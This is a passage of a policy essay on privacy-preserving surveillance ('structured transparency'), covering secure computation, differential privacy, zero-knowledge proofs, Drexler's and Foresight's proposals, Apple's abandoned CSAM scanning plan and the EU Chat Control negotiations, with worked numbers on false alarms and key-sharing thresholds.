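Secure computation provides input privacy. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of patients with a rare infection, but none wants to reveal its own count. Each splits its count into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Total |
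|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 31 | −45 | 18 | 4 |
| B's count | −12 | 40 | −21 | 7 |
| C's count | 9 | 16 | −23 | 2 |
| Published sum | 28 | 11 | −26 | 13 |

The hospitals learn that there are 13 patients, and no hospital has seen another's count. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single piece of a count reveals nothing about it. In theory, they can do any calculation this way. Homomorphic encryption similarly lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted data, but it requires a lot of computation even for simple tasks.

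Secure computation does not protect the output. If hospitals A and B compare notes, they can subtract 4 and 7 from 13 and learn that C has two patients. Differential privacy limits such deductions by adding random noise to the result. It guarantees that, for any possible result,

P(result with one person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without that person's data)

where designers choose ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The same guarantee makes the technique useless for finding an attacker. Suppose an alarm sounds by mistake 1 percent of the time when nobody is plotting. If ε is 0.1, adding a plotter's records can raise that chance to at most 1.1 percent. Differential privacy suits statistics such as infections per district, whereas a search for one person has to reveal something about that person.

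Trusted hardware is a sealed area of a chip that runs an approved program on data the computer's owner cannot read. It is much faster than homomorphic encryption, but everyone has to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that extracted secrets from the sealed areas of Intel's chips.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A customer could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth, and an agency could prove to an auditor that it ran only approved searches without showing the auditor anyone's records. Of these techniques, it is the most useful for watching the overseer.

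SecureDNA's screening of DNA orders shows that some of these techniques already work in practice, at least for one narrow question. But Trask and colleagues warn that the techniques enforce whatever rules their designers choose. A company could analyze its users' activity while keeping it perfectly encrypted and still use the results to manipulate them.

### Drexler's case for security without dominance

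Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, proposed the name "structured transparency". His *Security without dystopia* (2024) applies the idea to threats such as bioterrorism and rogue AI. Under his proposal, AI searches for patterns that indicate a threat. Redaction removes details before anyone sees a record, query filtering blocks improper questions, and rate limits restrict how many questions anyone can ask. The overseers' access follows agreed rules, and others can revoke it.

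A useful limit would have to apply to the number of people whose records are returned, rather than to the number of searches. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. If each number had 75 contacts, three-hop searches from that many seeds could return more than 120 million numbers, while one-hop searches would return only 22,500.

AI monitoring software that reports only patterns people have already agreed on will miss new methods of attack. But if the software may report anything it classifies as threatening, the agreement no longer limits what it reports. A compromise would let AI propose new patterns but require several independent bodies to approve each one before the system could report a match.

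Drexler also sees an international use for structured transparency, which could let a state prove limited facts about its weapons or treaty compliance without exposing everything else. When one state arms to defend itself, its neighbors may fear an attack and arm too. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects structured transparency to his hope that rivals could make verifiable commitments and slow their arms races. States could then gain security without any of them dominating the rest.

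A government could also prove to its neighbors, without revealing any customer's name, that its DNA suppliers screen every order. This could reduce the pressure that Bostrom expects on countries that refuse surveillance.

The international part of the proposal is more plausible than the domestic part, because a state that suspects cheating can withdraw and still have its own army, whereas citizens have no way out of their country's monitoring system if they suspect that the police have changed the rules. Drexler acknowledges that the computation is complex and that reliability and trust are hard to establish.

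### Multipolar active shields

Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller apply similar tools to physical force in the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*. They want to avoid two dangers. One, which they call "small kills all", is that cheap technology will let ever fewer people cause ever greater destruction. The other is that a government powerful enough to stop those people will itself become a single point of failure. Its power would attract people who want to abuse it, and even honest leaders could face extortion. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's warning that if one central power governed the world, it could destroy civilization by destroying itself.

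One proposal is a "multipolar active shield". Sensors would collect encrypted data about dangerous technologies, and software would show people only the information that met criteria they had agreed on beforehand. Machines would then stop the attack. Many separate parties would run the parts of the shield, and each part would monitor the others as well as the public. If one went rogue, the rest would have to gather enough force to defeat it.

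That last condition depends on how evenly the parties share power. If five states each supply a fifth of the force, any four can overcome the other, but if one supplies 60 percent, the rest cannot stop it even together. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller recognize that American military dominance and China's rise are a serious obstacle to such a balance, and that both countries would have to give up considerable power. They also have no simple answer to the danger that one side would deploy its shield first, or that a rival would attack to prevent this.

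Misuse of encrypted monitoring can be harder to detect than misuse of armed guards. If one part of the shield attacks someone, the other parts can see it, but they may see nothing if it secretly copies a file. Because the system is also supposed to hide most of what it observes, it is hard to prove that it isn't leaking.

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, so inspectors can look for them without disturbing many people. Dangerous biology can take place at the scale of molecules in a small building, so the authors doubt that homes could remain entirely private. "We should be aghast at the degree of surveillance and enforcement considered here," they write. They also fear that an active shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover. They would still try to build one, because they expect pervasive surveillance anyway and think a version without internal controls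 would be worse.

This reasoning is only as strong as the prediction behind it. If clean air, vaccines and supplier checks could reduce the danger enough, building the sensors would create the risk of takeover for little benefit. Officials have also rejected privacy protections before. William Binney, a senior NSA official, developed a prototype called ThinThread that would have decrypted a person's data only after a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, the agency canceled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections, although the encryption had not failed.

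### Letting citizens watch the officials

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposed limiting the abuse of surveillance by making it mutual. Under this "reciprocal transparency," citizens could watch officials as closely as officials watch them. Corrupt police would then have as much to fear from cameras as criminals do.

Duettmann, Peterson and Miller object that this would destroy privacy, and that equal access does not give people equal ability to analyze what they see. AI weakens the second objection by making it cheap to watch officials, who are few. Reading a year of one person's records costs about 21 cents, so a newspaper could examine all 535 members of Congress for about $112.

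But a government can do more than citizens can with what it learns. A newspaper that discovers a crime can publish it, while a prosecutor can bring charges and a tax agency can start an audit. Someone with an embarrassing but lawful secret is also vulnerable to blackmail, even if the blackmailer has secrets too. Reciprocal transparency therefore works only where courts and voters can still punish the officials that citizens expose.

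Parts of Brin's idea would fit well with encrypted monitoring, since citizens' records could stay hidden while officials' use of the system became public. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller propose that armed drones carry recorders and that governments release the footage of any killing after a delay, which could be as long as 20 years. A monitoring agency could likewise publish a signed log of its searches, with names removed, after a few months. The NSA published no such log for its corporate store, and the court's orders did not require it to record analysts' searches there.

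### A system that reports only one pathogen

Suppose a country builds a system that may report only attempts to make the smallpox virus without permission. Smallpox is a favorable case because only two laboratories in the world officially keep the virus and almost nobody else has a good reason to make it. The system compares encrypted records from DNA suppliers, sellers of laboratory equipment and AI companies. It identifies someone only if their combined records match an approved pattern.

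Virologists would have to write the pattern, because police and programmers would not know which purchases matter. Publishing all of it would tell attackers what to avoid, but the virologists could publish a digital fingerprint of it, so the public could tell whenever someone changed it. A zero-knowledge proof could then confirm that the system was running the approved version. Neither the fingerprint nor the proof would show that the pattern was good, or that it didn't also match people who develop smallpox vaccines, so independent scientists with security clearance would need to test it on the records of ordinary laboratories.

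To prevent one agency from changing the pattern or opening records alone, designers could split the key among five bodies, such as a court, a health agency, a scientific academy, a privacy regulator and an opposition-controlled committee. Suppose each body decides independently, with a 10 percent chance of approving an improper request and a 95 percent chance of answering a genuine alarm in time. The results are as follows.

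| Bodies that must agree | Improper request succeeds | Genuine alarm opens in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41 percent | Almost 100 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001 percent | 77 percent |

Requiring all five protects best against abuse, but it lets any one of them block a real alarm through delay or a technical fault. Requiring three of the five is better for opening an alarm. Changing the pattern is usually less urgent, so the rules could require all five for that.

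The health agency and the police should probably both receive the alarm, so that neither could suppress it or act on it alone. The alarm would contain only the matching records and the person's identity. Investigators would immediately want more information, since a few purchases are hard to interpret without context. They should have to ask a judge for it, as they would after an ordinary tip.

People alone would decide how to respond to an alarm. A biosafety inspector could first call the laboratory and ask for its permit, and police could search the premises if the answer was unsatisfactory. But the cryptography would not prevent police from starting with a raid, or from using an alarm as an excuse to arrest someone they already disliked.

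The system would sometimes flag innocent people. If 100,000 people bought relevant supplies and the pattern wrongly matched one in 10,000 of them each year, there would be ten false alarms a year. If someone tried to make smallpox once every 20 years, there would be 200 false alarms for each genuine attempt. Ten cases a year is few enough to investigate carefully, but each person wrongly flagged would need a way to challenge the finding, have the record erased and receive compensation for any damage.

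False data are another problem. A cryptographic signature can prove that a record came from a particular supplier, but not that the customer gave a real name. An attacker could buy materials under a rival's identity. Programmers call this the oracle problem. A system that acts on reports about the physical world cannot verify them from the reports alone.

The most serious limitation is that an attacker could choose another pathogen. Officials would then have a good reason to add influenza, later a list of toxins, and eventually explosives. Each addition might be sensible, but together they would bring the system closer to general surveillance. Bostrom wants protection even against weapons nobody has foreseen, which no list can provide. The software would need to recognize unfamiliar preparations, so nobody could say in advance what it might report. An attacker who needed nothing from a supplier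 would also leave no records to compare.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

Technology companies and governments have already tried to search private data for one kind of content, images of child sexual abuse. The Stack recounts that in August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find such images by matching digital fingerprints. An iPhone would check each photo as its owner uploaded it to iCloud, Apple's storage service. Apple could not open any matching photo until an account had about 30 of them. According to Cult of Mac, human reviewers would then confirm the finding before anyone informed the authorities.

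The plan included several features of structured transparency. Apple would learn nothing about photos that didn't match. It also promised to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organizations in different countries had supplied, so that no single government could add a picture to the list.

The threshold of 30 would have made accidental accusations very rare. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by chance and a user has 10,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is

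10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01

If a single match were enough to flag someone, about 1 percent of users would come under suspicion, or 10 million out of a billion. With a threshold of 30 matches, almost no one would be flagged by chance alone. But within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and deliberately produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that the program was not the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such fakes.

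Client-side scanning checks content on a person's own device, before encryption or after decryption. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) conclude that it creates serious risks for everyone and gives the police help that is "at best problematic". They argue that it can fail, criminals can evade it, and those who control it can abuse it. In their view, scanning on the device does not protect people, because they keep their most private material there. A phone that can recognize an illegal photo could also recognize a banned leaflet if someone changed the list of content it scans for.

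Apple paused the plan after protests and dropped it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In 2023, Sarah Gardner, head of the child-safety group Heat Initiative, asked Apple why it had backed down and argued that the original design had made the company a leader in privacy. Apple replied that it could not practically build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. AppleInsider's *Apple provides detailed reasoning behind abandoning iPhone CSAM detection* quotes Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy, warning that thieves could exploit the scanning and that searching for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

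Apple decided that it could not guarantee how others would later use the system, though it had not found the cryptography to be broken. Apple has good reason to worry about this because it sells phones in China, whose government could threaten to close the market if Apple refused to use a new list.

### The European proposal

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a broader law, which critics call Chat Control. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the proposal would have let authorities order a messaging company to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months, or for grooming (approaching a child online intending to abuse them) for up to 12. The orders could have covered even companies that offer end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message.

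The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in November 2023. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping the mandatory orders and letting companies scan voluntarily. Euronews (2025) reported that Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, called the resulting Council position "a Trojan Horse" for mass scanning without warrants.

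The temporary legal basis for voluntary scanning expired on April 3, 2026. The member states approved a replacement on July 23, with only Hungary opposed (Council of the EU, 2026). The replacement lasts until April 3, 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted services (CADE, *Council of the EU approves interim rules*). Companies may send a suspected case to the authorities only after a person has checked it (Bluewin, *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*).

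The permanent law remained unsettled in early December. The Council and the Parliament mainly disagree over whether companies should be free to scan all users, as the Council wants, or be required to scan suspects, as the Parliament wants (Meister, 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*). The Parliament also insists on a judge's approval and would limit the search to known images (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). At least nine member states would also let companies search for new images and grooming, according to a leaked German cable summarized in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

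In June, the negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But a paper leaked on December 1 showed that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, had proposed removing their explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning. According to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026), the German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The member states' ambassadors met on December 2, and the negotiators scheduled a session for December 8 that they hoped would be their last.

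The rule on client-side scanning has therefore been unstable throughout 2026. Companies could use it until April, the July rules excluded it, and the Irish proposal might allow it again. None of this required a change in technology. But the Parliament let the old rules lapse and got encrypted messages excluded, so elected representatives could still restrict the scanning.

### The case for scanning

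Supporters of scanning argue that investigating only suspects leaves most offenders undiscovered. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says the problem is too large for that approach, according to TechRadar's *Over 600 scientists urge EU lawmakers to halt private message scanning*. The foundation also says that matching known images is effective, already in use and respectful of privacy. Its technology chief, Dan Sexton, has called common technical objections misconceptions.

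Member states say voluntary detection helps police identify victims and prosecute offenders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*. The EPP Group, the largest in the Parliament, argues that the rules' lapse in April created a blind spot that abusers could exploit. Spain's negotiator noted that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Searching posted videos, however, does not require reading private messages.

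These arguments are substantial, and stronger than the equivalent ones for finding small attackers. Child abuse images are common enough that investigators can measure how many victims a system helps them find, which they cannot do for engineered pandemics. Each copy of an abuse image also further harms the child in it, so even a system that misses most copies does some good.

The case is much weaker for new images and grooming. In a December 2026 letter reported by TechRadar, more than 600 scientists wrote that nobody can currently build a detector for these with error rates below a few percent. If software judged the messages of 300 million Europeans once a week and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of them, it would flag three million people a week. If checking each took one minute, the companies would need 1,250 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent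 people's conversations.

The scientists also have doubts about matching known images, because offenders can alter a picture to avoid detection and false matches can implicate innocent people. A threshold like Apple's can reduce the risk to innocent people. Matching still lets someone specify exactly what the system looks for.

This distinction also applies to defense against small attackers. Checking a DNA order against a list of known hazards is like matching known images. Reading conversations to decide who intends to build a weapon is closer to detecting grooming, and encryption doesn't make that judgment more accurate. Structured transparency therefore suits supplier checks much better than searches for suspicious people.

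### Which dangers cryptography can remove

| Danger | What cryptography can do | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| An official copies everyone's records | Keep the records unreadable without several keys | Stop agencies from buying or collecting another copy |
| An analyst searches in secret | Reject unapproved searches and record every approved one | Read the log and punish abuse |
| Officials change the target | Make the change visible and require several approvals | Refuse bad changes |
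| Police overreact to an alarm | Nothing | Require warrants, hear appeals and compensate victims |
| One faction captures all the overseers | Force it to capture several bodies instead of one | Keep their appointment and funding independent |

Cryptography is most useful against bulk access and secret searches, which were central problems in the NSA's phone-records program. It could also provide a way to end temporary surveillance, which Bostrom's case for it lacks. If enough keyholders destroyed their shares, the stored records would become unreadable, even to an agency that wanted to keep them. But the sensors would remain, and a later government could connect them to a new database.

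Capture of the overseers is the hardest danger to prevent. When three of five keyholders must approve a request, an improper one has only a 0.9 percent chance of success, but that figure assumes the keyholders decide independently. If one president appoints all five and they always follow his wishes, the chance of success is the chance that he is willing to abuse the system. Adding keyholders would not help if he appointed them too.

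A country could give one share to a foreign government or an international court, which its own leaders could not dismiss. In a multipolar world, rival states might exchange such shares, so that each could block changes to what the other's system looked for. But few governments would let a rival delay an urgent search for a pathogen, and the rival might trade its consent for a favor. The arrangement also would not prevent a government from building a second system without foreign keyholders, much as the NSA built one without ThinThread's protections.
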